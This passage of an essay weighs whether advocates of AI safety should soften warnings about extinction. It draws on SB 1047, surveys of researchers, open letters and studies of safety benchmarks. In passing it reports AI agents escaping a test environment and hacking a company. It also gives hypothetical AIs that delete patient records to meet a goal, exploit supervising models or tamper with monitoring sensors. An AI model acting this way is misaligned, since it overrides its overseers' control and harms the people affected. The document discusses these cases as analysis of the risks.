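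The veto isn't enough to settle the disagreement, as Soares himself recognised, because a bill could fail either because it was too alarming or because politicians didn't understand its purpose. California would have needed a second bill with similar rules and a blunter justification to compare the two explanations.

The result also depended on Governor Newsom. The legislature had approved the bill, and *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* reports that Californians supported it by 62% to 25% in a poll whose wording both sides had agreed on. The account attributes the result to lobbying by Newsom's donors, especially the investor Ron Conway, who had helped him survive a recall campaign in 2021. It relies on anonymous supporters of the bill and is openly hostile to Newsom, but if it is right, softer or stronger warnings might have made little difference.

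In his veto message, Newsom noted that he had signed over a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" from AI in the previous 30 days. Defenders of softening can say that warnings about familiar harms produce laws. Critics can answer that those laws let him look active on AI while he blocked the bill aimed at catastrophe.

The friend was later surprised by how well prominent people received Soares and Yudkowsky's book, and began to doubt his own sense of what Washington would accept. But he pointed out that candour working in 2025 doesn't show that it would have worked in 2023.

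SB 1047's mild wording did not protect its supporters from suspicion. Many opponents called the bill a plot by the big AI companies to keep out smaller competitors, and some kept saying so after OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed it. But the fight seems to have won supporters some trust on the left. *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* describes surprisingly fair coverage in socialist magazines, whose writers had suspected AI safety advocates of working for the industry. The post attributes this to advocates having shown they would oppose powerful technology companies.

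### Scientists who take a position

Climate researchers have tested part of the defenders' prediction. In 2014 John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University asked American adults to read a short biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one Facebook post by him. The posts ranged from general statements to support for specific policies, and the researchers measured how credible readers found him. A co-author described the design in *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*, published in The Conversation.

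Most of the 1,235 participants did not think less of Wilson for advocating a policy, according to The Scientist's *The Science of Science Advocacy*. PsyPost reported that his credibility suffered only when he called for more nuclear power plants. Simon Donner, a scientist who wrote a commentary on the study, welcomed it but warned colleagues not to treat it as "a green light" to say anything they liked without considering the consequences (*Public may be more accepting of advocacy*, 2017).

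This is mildly encouraging for candid speakers, since it suggests people don't automatically distrust an expert who openly takes a side. But a call to halt AI development may be more like the call for nuclear plants than a general appeal for action on climate change. The participants also read one post by a stranger on a subject they already knew about, whereas a legislator may be hearing about extinction from AI for the first time.

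Nobody in the experiment found out later that Wilson had been hiding his main concern. The closest evidence on how people react to such a discovery comes from the negotiation experiments by Rogers and colleagues, in which sellers judged a buyer much less honest after learning that the buyer had misled them with true statements. Together, the two sets of experiments tend to support stating a controversial view early, but they come from very different settings, and neither compared an early warning about extinction with a late one.

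### Accusations of a hidden agenda

Outsiders have repeatedly accused AI safety funders and advocates of hiding something. The best-known accusation appeared in October 2023, the same month Leahy and Alfour accused people in the movement of hiding their beliefs. Politico reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks through a non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service.

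The critics Politico quoted thought these people talked about extinction too much. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that emphasizing existential danger would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, called the catastrophic warnings "speculative science fiction". When he said "It's all kind of hidden", he meant that lawmakers might not know about the conflicts of interest behind the advice. David Skaggs, who had chaired the board of the congressional ethics office, thought the arrangement looked like an attempt to mask who was behind the fellows.

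Horizon's director replied that the programme neither screened applicants for belief in long-term AI risk nor pursued particular policies. An Open Philanthropy spokesman said the funder had played no active role in choosing or placing fellows. But Politico found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said it would consider candidates who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks", though it also said fellows didn't need any particular worldview. A researcher at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that Open Philanthropy funds, had circulated a plan for licensing AI developers and asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said this was because the plan wasn't final.

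The story spread to Fortune, where Lazzaro (2023) wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* later returned to Horizon and its links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has long prioritized AI.

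Evidence that the accusation harmed the fellows much is harder to find. Several congressional offices told Politico that their fellows worked under supervision, and the Senate Commerce Committee had already hired its fellow full-time. But the fellows' employers had an obvious reason to defend them, and these comments appeared in the original article, so they can't show how lawmakers reacted to it.

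The accusations became louder in 2026. In July, experimental OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and many public warnings followed. In September, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reported that senior figures in the Trump administration were attacking effective altruism. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) questioned the independence of groups that had issued warnings. Trump's adviser David Sacks spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (AFP, 2026).

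*How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, published in the student newspaper the Stanford Review, described a "premeditated effort" to win public support for slowing AI down. Its evidence was mostly shared funders, past jobs, political donations and accounts on the EA Forum. This shows that people knew one another and had the same funders, but it is far from proof that they planned a deception. Its targets included an open letter in which 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to slow the automation of AI development. The signers were accused even though they had stated their position publicly.

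These accusers mostly complain about money and coordination. Soares predicted a different complaint, from a legislator who had heard about bioweapons for a year and then learned that the speaker was really afraid of extinction. Such a legislator might stop returning calls, and few outsiders would know. Still, the accusations suggest that neither mild nor blunt language protects an advocate whose funding looks concealed. An advocate who had also concealed a fear of extinction would give accusers a much more compelling story.

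Supporters of the movement say the accusations against it are losing force. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, thezvi wrote that opponents were getting "diminishing returns" and quoted Soares's account of a meeting with one representative that six members of Congress ended up joining. Both men want the warnings to succeed. The Hugging Face attack could also have increased lawmakers' interest enough to hide any damage from the accusations.

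### When the alarm seems wrong

Candid speakers can lose trust too, especially if they sound certain about something that then doesn't happen. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a listener gives even odds that an alarmed expert understands AI. The listener assumes the coming year will pass without a catastrophe if the expert doesn't understand it. The expert says there is a 90% chance of catastrophe within the year, and no catastrophe happens. The listener's confidence in the expert falls from 50% to about 9%. If the expert had said 10%, it would have fallen only to about 47%.

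An expert who believes the risk is 90% should say so, and accept losing credibility if the year passes without a disaster. But someone who believes it is 10% and says 90% to get attention misrepresents their view as much as someone who softens it, and will probably lose credibility sooner.

Advocates can also lose trust by overstating how many informed people are worried. In the discussion under *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, one commenter reported often seeing sceptics complain, as some of Hobbhahn's listeners did, that advocates rely on a tiny chance of an enormous disaster. Soares answered that hardly anyone who has studied the subject thinks the danger is that small, and that advocates who retreat to that argument do a lot of damage. Other participants objected that they knew of informed sceptics who put the risk at around 1% or less, and one of them said that Soares's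 claim was simply wrong. An advocate who tells a senator that all serious people are worried could be corrected in the same way.

A forecast of extinction also can't earn the forecaster credibility, because if it is right, nobody will be left to trust her more. She can only lose it as years pass without a disaster. A warning about AI-assisted hacking, however, can come true while the listener is still in office. This is the best reason to think that advocates can earn credibility by warning about nearer dangers, and they can do so without hiding the larger one. An advocate can predict a rise in hacking, which the listener can check, and also say that extinction worries her more.

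Careful wording also helps protect credibility. The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives no date and depends on someone building superintelligence, so a year without a catastrophe doesn't contradict it. But listeners who remember only being told that everyone would die may still trust its authors less as such years pass.

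## Whether individual caution hides what experts believe

A researcher can leave extinction out of a talk without deceiving her audience. But if most of her colleagues do the same, people outside the field will conclude that hardly any expert fears extinction, and the colleagues may conclude it too. Critics of softened messaging consider this a separate harm, which can occur even if no individual speaker has done wrong.

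Leahy and Alfour told people who felt stuck in the Overton window that "it is because YOU ARE the Overton window". The range of respectable opinion is made up of what respected people say, so an expert who stays quiet because a view sounds extreme helps keep it sounding extreme. They also imagined the reverse, in which two respected organisations, ARC and Open Philanthropy, would announce that AGI progress should stop. Safety staff at the AI companies would echo them, then the companies' leaders would, and everyone would start to coordinate only after that.

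### How caution adds up

Suppose a city has 100 AI researchers and 50 of them think AI could well kill everyone. Five say so in public, and the other 45 talk about unreliable software instead. Anyone who goes by public statements will conclude that about 5% of researchers are worried. The 45 can make the same mistake about one another, because each knows she is softening her own view but takes everyone else's mild words at face value. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when members of a group misjudge one another's private views because they all judge by public behaviour.

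The economist Timur Kuran used the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants or believes because of perceived social pressure. In his account, people weigh the satisfaction of speaking truthfully against how others will treat them, which depends partly on how many have already taken the same side. A researcher who thinks she is one of five worried about AI extinction risk has more to fear from speaking plainly than one who knows she is one of 50. Kuran used the idea to explain why the communist governments of Eastern Europe looked stable until 1989 and then fell within months.

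In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how much can depend on a single cautious person. His example was a riot, but it applies equally well to speaking out. Each of 100 people has a different threshold, from 0 to 99, for how many others must speak before she will.

1. The person with threshold 0 speaks without waiting for anyone.
2. The person with threshold 1 now has one predecessor, so she speaks too.
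3. Two speakers are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have spoken.

If the threshold of 1 is changed to 2, the first person still speaks, but nobody else is willing to follow a single speaker, so the chain stops there. The only difference between the two groups is that one person is slightly more cautious, yet an observer would think the first group was unanimous and the second had one crank among 99 calm colleagues.

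One bold person can also restart the chain. Suppose someone in the stalled group with a threshold of 50 resigns and speaks anyway. Two people are now speaking, which brings in both people with a threshold of 2. That makes four speakers, which is enough for the people with thresholds of 3 and 4, and the rest follow.

This is the critics' best argument against caution that seems harmless. Someone who is waiting for others to speak first doesn't count a softened warning, so softening can keep people silent even if it misleads no listener. But Granovetter chose thresholds that make his group as fragile as possible. If several people need only one or two others to go first, one cautious colleague makes no difference. Nobody can observe the thresholds of real AI researchers.

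A researcher told privately that half the field is worried might still hesitate to speak up, unsure whether the others had heard the same thing. Researchers need common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A public statement with names can provide it, because each signer sees the other names and knows that the others can see hers.

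### What researchers report in surveys

Individual caution hides what researchers believe only if they are privately more worried than they sound. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed authors from leading AI conferences and journals since 2016. One question is how likely AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 2023 survey, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), had 2,778 participants. The median answer to this question was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

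AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the same general question. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

These figures show considerable worry, but not specifically about extinction, because someone who expects everyone to survive under a permanent AI dictatorship could also give a high answer. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies (about one in ten) and analysed 1,580 of them. People with strong views may have been more likely to reply. AI Impacts thinks the sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading companies, because those companies now publish less in the conferences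 and journals it sampled from.

The wording of survey questions also affects the answers. Respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task, and more cheaply, by 2042, but they didn't expect it to be possible to automate every occupation until 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the known weaknesses of expert surveys. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the 2023 survey for how it framed the extinction question.

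The surveys make private worry plausible, but their publicity weakens the case for pluralistic ignorance. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the first survey was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017, so any researcher who wondered what colleagues thought could have looked it up. In a direct test, researchers would each give their own estimate and guess the typical colleague's. If the guesses were much lower than the estimates, that would support the critics. The results above include only researchers' own estimates.

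### What they sign

The Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* in May 2023. The signatories agreed that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. In the introduction, the center wrote that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to "create common knowledge" of how many experts took them seriously.

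More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk. HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter*, drawing on the New York Times, described it as a "coming-out" for some industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private. That supports the critics' account of the years before 2023. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said he kept the statement short to unite experts who might disagree on specifics. It therefore includes no probability, date or remedy, and people who put the risk at 1% or at 90% could sign it with equal sincerity.

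Employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July 2026, shortly after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They wrote that AI could bring "a dramatically better future" but that its capabilities might accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not mention extinction or death, or ask anyone to slow down yet.

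The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thought the letter succeeded in large part because of what it left out. People who wanted the option of slowing down could sign without agreeing that it was time to do so or endorsing a particular view of the danger. He would have been more explicit, but he judged that the drafters had been about as plain as they could be without losing signatures.

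Soares called the letter progress but "softpedaling". He was harshest about the phrase "To realize AI's potential", because he thought that potential included wiping everyone out. He was less critical of "address emerging risks", but suspected that readers would think of models that hack other companies, while signatories would mean a future AI that could wipe out humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that this wording was "maximally ambiguous on purpose", but defended it.

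That ambiguity limits the common knowledge the letter can create. Every signatory now knows that hundreds of colleagues want tools for slowing AI down, but can't tell from the text how many colleagues fear extinction.

The comments some signatories left give a better idea of their views, which vary widely. In *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list from the first day, Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic calls building things smarter than humans without knowing how to control them "an insane and suicidal thing to do". Her colleague Jeremy Hadfield doesn't believe the present pace is dangerous yet. Nate Kratzer of Meta thinks good outcomes are most likely, but that the chance of catastrophe is high enough to take seriously. Danny Sawyer of Google warns that careless attempts to pace AI could do more harm than good.

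| Source | What it covers | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 statement | Extinction, by name | How likely signatories think it is |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, with probabilities | Which of the two respondents fear, and who they are |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Loss of understanding or control, and tools for slowing down | Whether signatories fear extinction |

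Comparing survey answers with signatures on the letter can't show how much experts conceal their views, or whether they do. About half of the researchers surveyed by AI Impacts put the risk at 10% or more. Only about 4% of staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed the letter by the evening of its release, according to a count that Mowshowitz quotes (9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind). But AI Impacts surveyed published researchers, whereas the count covered everyone the companies employ and took its staff numbers from LinkedIn. Many employees may not have seen the letter on its first day, and others may have feared extinction but disliked what the letter requested.

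### A resignation in September

Better evidence of concealment came from Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic and announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He wrote that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes him as saying that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", although he hears the same people express fear in private. This is almost exactly what Kuran meant by preference falsification, but it is one man's account and he did not name the people.

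Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied to Coxon within minutes, according to Mint's *How would AI actually kill us all?*. He agreed and put the chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) credited Coxon's post with prompting others at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI to warn of the danger. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, whom Leahy and Alfour had accused of "the loudest silence", warned publicly of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

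This looks like Granovetter's chain restarting after one person resigned. Coxon and Hubinger had both signed *Pacing the Frontier*, so within six weeks two of its signatories were making a far stronger claim than the one in the letter.

But in a true cascade, people reveal views they had been hiding, and the best-known of these speakers hadn't been hiding theirs. In 2023, Hubinger and Christiano had both publicly stated their views on stopping AI development. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* noted that many top executives at OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar statements before. Christiano said he "now" saw a meaningful risk of losing control very soon, which suggests that his estimate had changed. The summer's hacking incidents and faster progress gave everyone new reasons for alarm at about the same time, so they could have spoken up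 together without copying one another.

The non-profit Palisade Research later published interviews with 12 current and former employees of the leading companies. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss, according to SMARTmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Palisade admits the group isn't representative. It found people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree to take part, and safety teams are overrepresented. The interviews show that staff can now say such things under their own names, but not how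 many of their colleagues share these views.

### Real disagreement

Many experts who don't warn of extinction don't expect it. In the 2024 survey, 49% of respondents put the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment below 10%, and they had little reason to hide their fears because their answers were anonymous. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) also found that the 25 leading researchers interviewed disagreed about whether AI could set off a runaway cycle of self-improvement and how dangerous that would be.

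Some experts openly reject warnings about extinction, and critics would be wrong to assume that they are hiding their fear. The mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, calls predictions that AGI will soon kill everyone "irresponsible". He argues that improving parts of an AI system under human direction is very different from a system continually improving itself unaided.

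Later polls show the same mixture of concern and optimism. Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reported the results in Romanian. Almost 40% wanted developers to slow down work on the most advanced systems. 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI could become a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. Yet 48.5% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be fairly or very good, and most saw the main dangers in how people would use AI and in its effects on society.

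In November, Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reported that more than half of surveyed researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. This may be the same poll, with those who want a halt and those who want a slowdown counted together. Either way, it measures support for a policy, and a researcher can want AI to slow down because of fraud, unemployment or hacking while thinking extinction very unlikely.

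Joint statements can hide this disagreement as easily as they reveal shared fear. A list of 350 names shows that many respectable people take the risk of extinction seriously, but not how many others read the statement and declined to sign. It also hides differences among the signatories, so the most frightened can seem calmer than they are and the least frightened more alarmed.

### Pressure to sound alarmed

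Kuran's theory also implies that a sceptical employee may profess more fear of extinction than she feels if her organisation admires people who admit to that fear. Marks's remark that senior people at Anthropic tend to be more worried could describe sincere belief, but a newcomer who wants promotion might also take it as a hint about what to say.

Granovetter's model has the same weakness when used to infer what people believe. A threshold measures how many others must act before a person will. The person with a threshold of 99 speaks only after everyone else has, perhaps because silence has become more embarrassing than speech. All 100 people would then appear to agree, and an observer would know less about their opinions than an anonymous survey could have shown.

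Klainerman fears that warnings like Coxon's could start an "intensely vocal and moralizing" movement. According to International Business Times, the computer scientist Wendy Hall suggested that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing" while Anthropic and OpenAI prepare to sell shares to the public. Coxon had denied that it was a stunt. Outsiders can't tell from a warning's wording whether the alarm is sincere or motivated by fashion or profit.

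People can also overestimate how alarmed experts are. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave a mean probability of 50.5% for extinction or severe disempowerment when asked beforehand. This was about three times the mean in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, though the audience had chosen to come and the organisers had changed the question slightly. A student who took the audience's views as a guide to the whole field would have been badly misled, even though nobody had hidden their views.

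Leahy and Alfour asked for a norm of "publicly stating our true beliefs about grave matters", which should cover a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1%. But they urged readers to press acquaintances who privately favour a stop to say so "unequivocally", and to consider no longer making excuses for those who fumble. That is fair to someone who holds the belief, but hard on someone who is unsure. A disclosure norm gives outsiders reliable information only if giving a low estimate, or saying "I don't know", hurts the speaker no more than giving a high one.

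### Who still holds back

When Leahy and Alfour wrote, employees could plausibly fear that talking about catastrophe would make them look eccentric at work. That fear is much harder to justify now. In July 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*, which Dario Amodei had signed. In September Amodei called for slower development, and Altman agreed.

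These leaders have made it respectable to worry about speed, but people may still be uncomfortable giving their own odds of extinction. Coxon accused executives and senior researchers of softening their words, so a chief executive's public concern doesn't prove that he is saying everything he thinks.

Employees may have other reasons for caution. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic complained in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns publicly, The Hill reported, and six of them withheld their names. *Pacing the Frontier* was a mildly worded letter that its signatories' chief executives could support, but 267 of the 1,134 people who signed on the first day, or about 24%, stayed anonymous. Some may simply dislike publicity. The anonymous share was lower than in the 2024 letter, but the two letters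 asked for different things, so the difference doesn't prove that employees had become less afraid.

The position of policy organisations is harder to establish. Earlier in 2026 Alfour complained that many of them had arranged their work to avoid mentioning extinction, and that signatories of the 2023 statement had become less explicit since. His second complaint has become less accurate since September. Assessing the first requires evidence of what these organisations' staff privately believe, which the surveys of AI researchers don't provide. An organisation that doesn't want to expose individual employees could poll them anonymously and publish the full range of their estimates alongside its reports. Legislators would then know whether a report left out extinction because the staff weren't worried about it or because they had decided not to mention it.

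## Whether softened messages recruit people to the wrong problems

A student who hears that AI systems are unreliable may decide to spend a career making them reliable. Critics of softened messaging count this as a loss even if nobody deceived the student, because the speaker wanted help with extinction risk and got help with something else.

Vael Gates and Collin Burns asked machine learning researchers to rate readings about AI safety. A commenter discussing the study noticed that some of the better-liked readings were less emphatic about existential risk. The commenter accepted that gentler introductions might persuade more people, but thought they might also result in "people working on topics that are less relevant for existential safety". They hoped that someone would find or write material that was both persuasive and direct.

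Spelled out, the objection is a chain of four claims:

1. A mild pitch attracts people who care about the mild problem.
2. Those people choose projects by that problem's standards, such as whether a method improves a score that their colleagues recognise.
3. The label "AI safety" spreads to their work, and grants and jobs follow the label.
4. Work on extinction risk loses money, posts and attention that it would otherwise have had.

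Any of these steps might not happen. A student who entered the field out of concern about biased software might switch to extinction risk a year later, or funding might grow fast enough that nobody loses any.

A little evidence suggests that people who arrive for one reason tend to stick to it. Hobbhahn found that academics were more willing to present their existing topic as safety work than to change it, and the PauseAI campaigner who reached out to artists saw no new interest in extinction. But neither compared recruits who had heard different pitches, and the benchmark studies and expert interviews that bear on the rest of the chain don't either. A student club could do so by randomly assigning newcomers to a talk about unreliable software or one about extinction, then asking them three years later what they work on. Until someone does this, it is hard to tell whether a pitch changes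 what recruits do or mostly appeals to people who would have chosen that topic anyway.

### A researcher who studies altered images

Suppose a student hears the warning about hospital software and joins a laboratory that works on image recognition. An attacker can make the software miss a tumour by making calculated changes to a scan's pixels that are too small for a doctor to notice. In a common test, the attacker can change each pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels. The student trains the software on altered scans until the attack mostly fails. This work is useful and may make patients safer.

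Another worry is that a capable system will pursue a goal nobody intended. Suppose an AI manager learns in training to shorten a hospital's waiting list by arranging treatment. At the next hospital it has permission to edit the records, and it shortens the list by deleting names. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that a system's abilities carry over to a new situation but its goal does not carry over as its makers wanted. The system already sees well, and more reliable vision would only help it do what it was already doing.

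Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, gave a milder example, an automated assistant that can book a flight with a credit card but picks the wrong destination. They suggested that robustness researchers study such "competent errors" as well as misread images. They also warned researchers against focusing too heavily on any one simplified problem. At the time, most work on hostile inputs dealt with small changes to images.

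The student's work could still help indirectly, because many plans for controlling powerful AI have one system check another. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) imagine an AI that scores actions by how well they fit human values and a second AI that tries to earn high scores. If the scorer has blind spots, the second system can exploit them instead of behaving well, much as the attacker exploited the tumour software. The researcher Adam Gleave made a similar point in *Big Picture AI Safety*, a write-up of interviews with 17 AI safety experts in 2023 and early 2024. If every AI supervisor can be exploited, he said, the likely result is "a bunch of systems hacking each other", which would be hard to detect.

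So training software against an attacker is relevant to extinction risk, but the student's version of it falls far short of what the problem requires. Hendrycks and Mazeika accept that future threats are broader than today's tests. A powerful system wouldn't have to keep its changes small, could use an unforeseen attack, and might act where no human was looking. They also write that a fully robust model of human values "should be safe to optimize", which seems to assume that the model has the values right. A supervisor that counted short waiting lists as success would approve of the deleted names, even if it were very hard to fool.

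The student will probably do little to prevent extinction by spending ten years improving the pixel score, but could do a lot by moving on to attacks against AI supervisors. Someone who came because of hospital scans has no particular reason to make that move, since the pixel score is what colleagues and reviewers recognise. A recruiter could have given the student a reason by explaining how the same technique might matter for controlling powerful AI. In this example, leaving out that explanation does more damage than the choice of topic.

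### What safety benchmarks measure

If the safety label does drift onto other work, some of the field's benchmarks, the standard tests by which researchers compare models, should turn out to measure something else. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked this. "Safetywashing" is their word for presenting ordinary gains in ability as progress on safety. They proceeded in three steps:

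1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics and common-sense reasoning.
2. They calculated the single weighted combination of those scores on which the models differed most. It accounted for 70.8% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capabilities score.
3. They ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. The result can run from −100% (exactly opposite orders) to 100% (the same order).

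The researchers measured the ability of image software by its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard recognition test. They counted any correlation below 40% as low. For comparison, they cite a correlation of 81.5% between math scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Recognising natural photographs that software finds hard | 97.9% |
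| QuALITY | Understanding long texts; used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer; used to measure alignment | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Calculated pixel changes on ImageNet | Resisting the kind of attack in the example above | −41.8% |
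| Sycophancy | Not repeating a user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely tied to general ability, with more capable models scoring as safer. Developers can improve a model's score on those benchmarks by making the model bigger.

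This supports the complaint that "safety" is a loose label, but it doesn't fit the recruitment objection very well. Bias is a typical subject of softened messages, and the bias benchmarks were mostly unrelated to general ability. So was the student's work on altered images, though better software would have overtaken similar work on naturally difficult photographs. The benchmarks for alignment and for supervising very capable AI were among the most closely tied to general ability, and these subjects attract people who fear catastrophe. Ren and colleagues remark that research on such supervision had become popular among effective altruists at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but much less so in the wider field. People who already worry about extinction when they enter the field can evidently also spend years on problems that ordinary progress would have solved.

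Their explanation of how the "safety" label spreads doesn't depend on the message that recruited people either. Work by a safety team or a famous safety researcher counts as safety work because of who did it. Companies like to report rising safety scores, especially when regulators are watching, and researchers describe projects as safety work because funders pay for it. These incentives would affect a recruit who feared extinction as much as one who joined out of concern about biased software.

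A benchmark's correlation with general ability is also weak evidence of whether it matters for extinction. Scores on a test of stereotypes can be largely unrelated to general ability, and the test can still have nothing to do with whether AI kills everyone. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good. A high one mainly suggests that special effort may be unnecessary. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary of their paper, advises researchers to concentrate on safety problems that larger models don't solve.

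Some benchmarks also have uses that the correlations don't measure. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, had a correlation of 77.7%. Its creators hoped researchers would use it to study how people can get reliable answers from an AI that knows more than they do. A model's score on the questions is weak evidence of whether a method of supervising it works. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can hold the model fixed and compare only the methods, but they think people will ignore such customs once a benchmark becomes popular.

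A later study gives more reason to distrust the labels on safety benchmarks. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. Benchmarks meant to measure the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. This could mean that some are faulty, or that their designers had different but reasonable ideas of the concept. BBQ-accuracy, a widely used measure of bias, correlated more closely with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. It is often the only bias result companies report for a new model. Someone recruited to work on bias could therefore make little progress even on bias.

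Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that how closely a safety benchmark tracks general capability can depend on how it is scored. They tested up to 22 models on benchmarks for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools. One benchmark, R-Judge, has a model read records of an agent's behaviour and decide which are unsafe. On its main measure, a model that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.690, better than five of the 21 models with usable results. When Wang and colleagues averaged the models' accuracy on safe and unsafe records, the scores correlated at 0.71 with a test of general knowledge. When they counted only how often models recognised safe records, the correlation was 0.16, though it had been 0.85 when they had tested only nine models. They call their work exploratory, but that change is a good reason to be careful with any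 correlation based on a couple of dozen models, including those reported by Ren and colleagues.

### Selection for easy problems

The alignment researcher John Wentworth described another way people end up working on the wrong problems. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, published in December 2024, he compared most AI safety researchers to a drunk who loses his keys in the park and searches under a streetlight because he can see better there.

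Wentworth imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows when people can't check. After a few months she correctly realises that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical work on governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides so that a person can judge between them. He produces some small results, feels he is making progress, and carries on with his funders' support. It is much easier to see that Bob has produced something than to measure whether he has improved humanity's chances. When this happens across a field, most people end up working on whatever is easy, whether or not it matters.

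He adds that newcomers flinch from hard problems. A third researcher, Carol, notices that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She wonders for a few seconds how to manage without trustworthy sensors, sees no way to begin, and goes back to something easier. She can always justify this afterwards, for instance by saying that partial progress is useful or that future AI systems will handle the hard part. Often she doesn't need to, because the people around her treat her work as useful.

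Wentworth mainly blames recruitment through effective altruist student clubs, which he says bring in fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates. He thinks progress on the central problems takes roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a physics postdoc. He would recruit people at that level and have them form a community mostly separate from the existing one.

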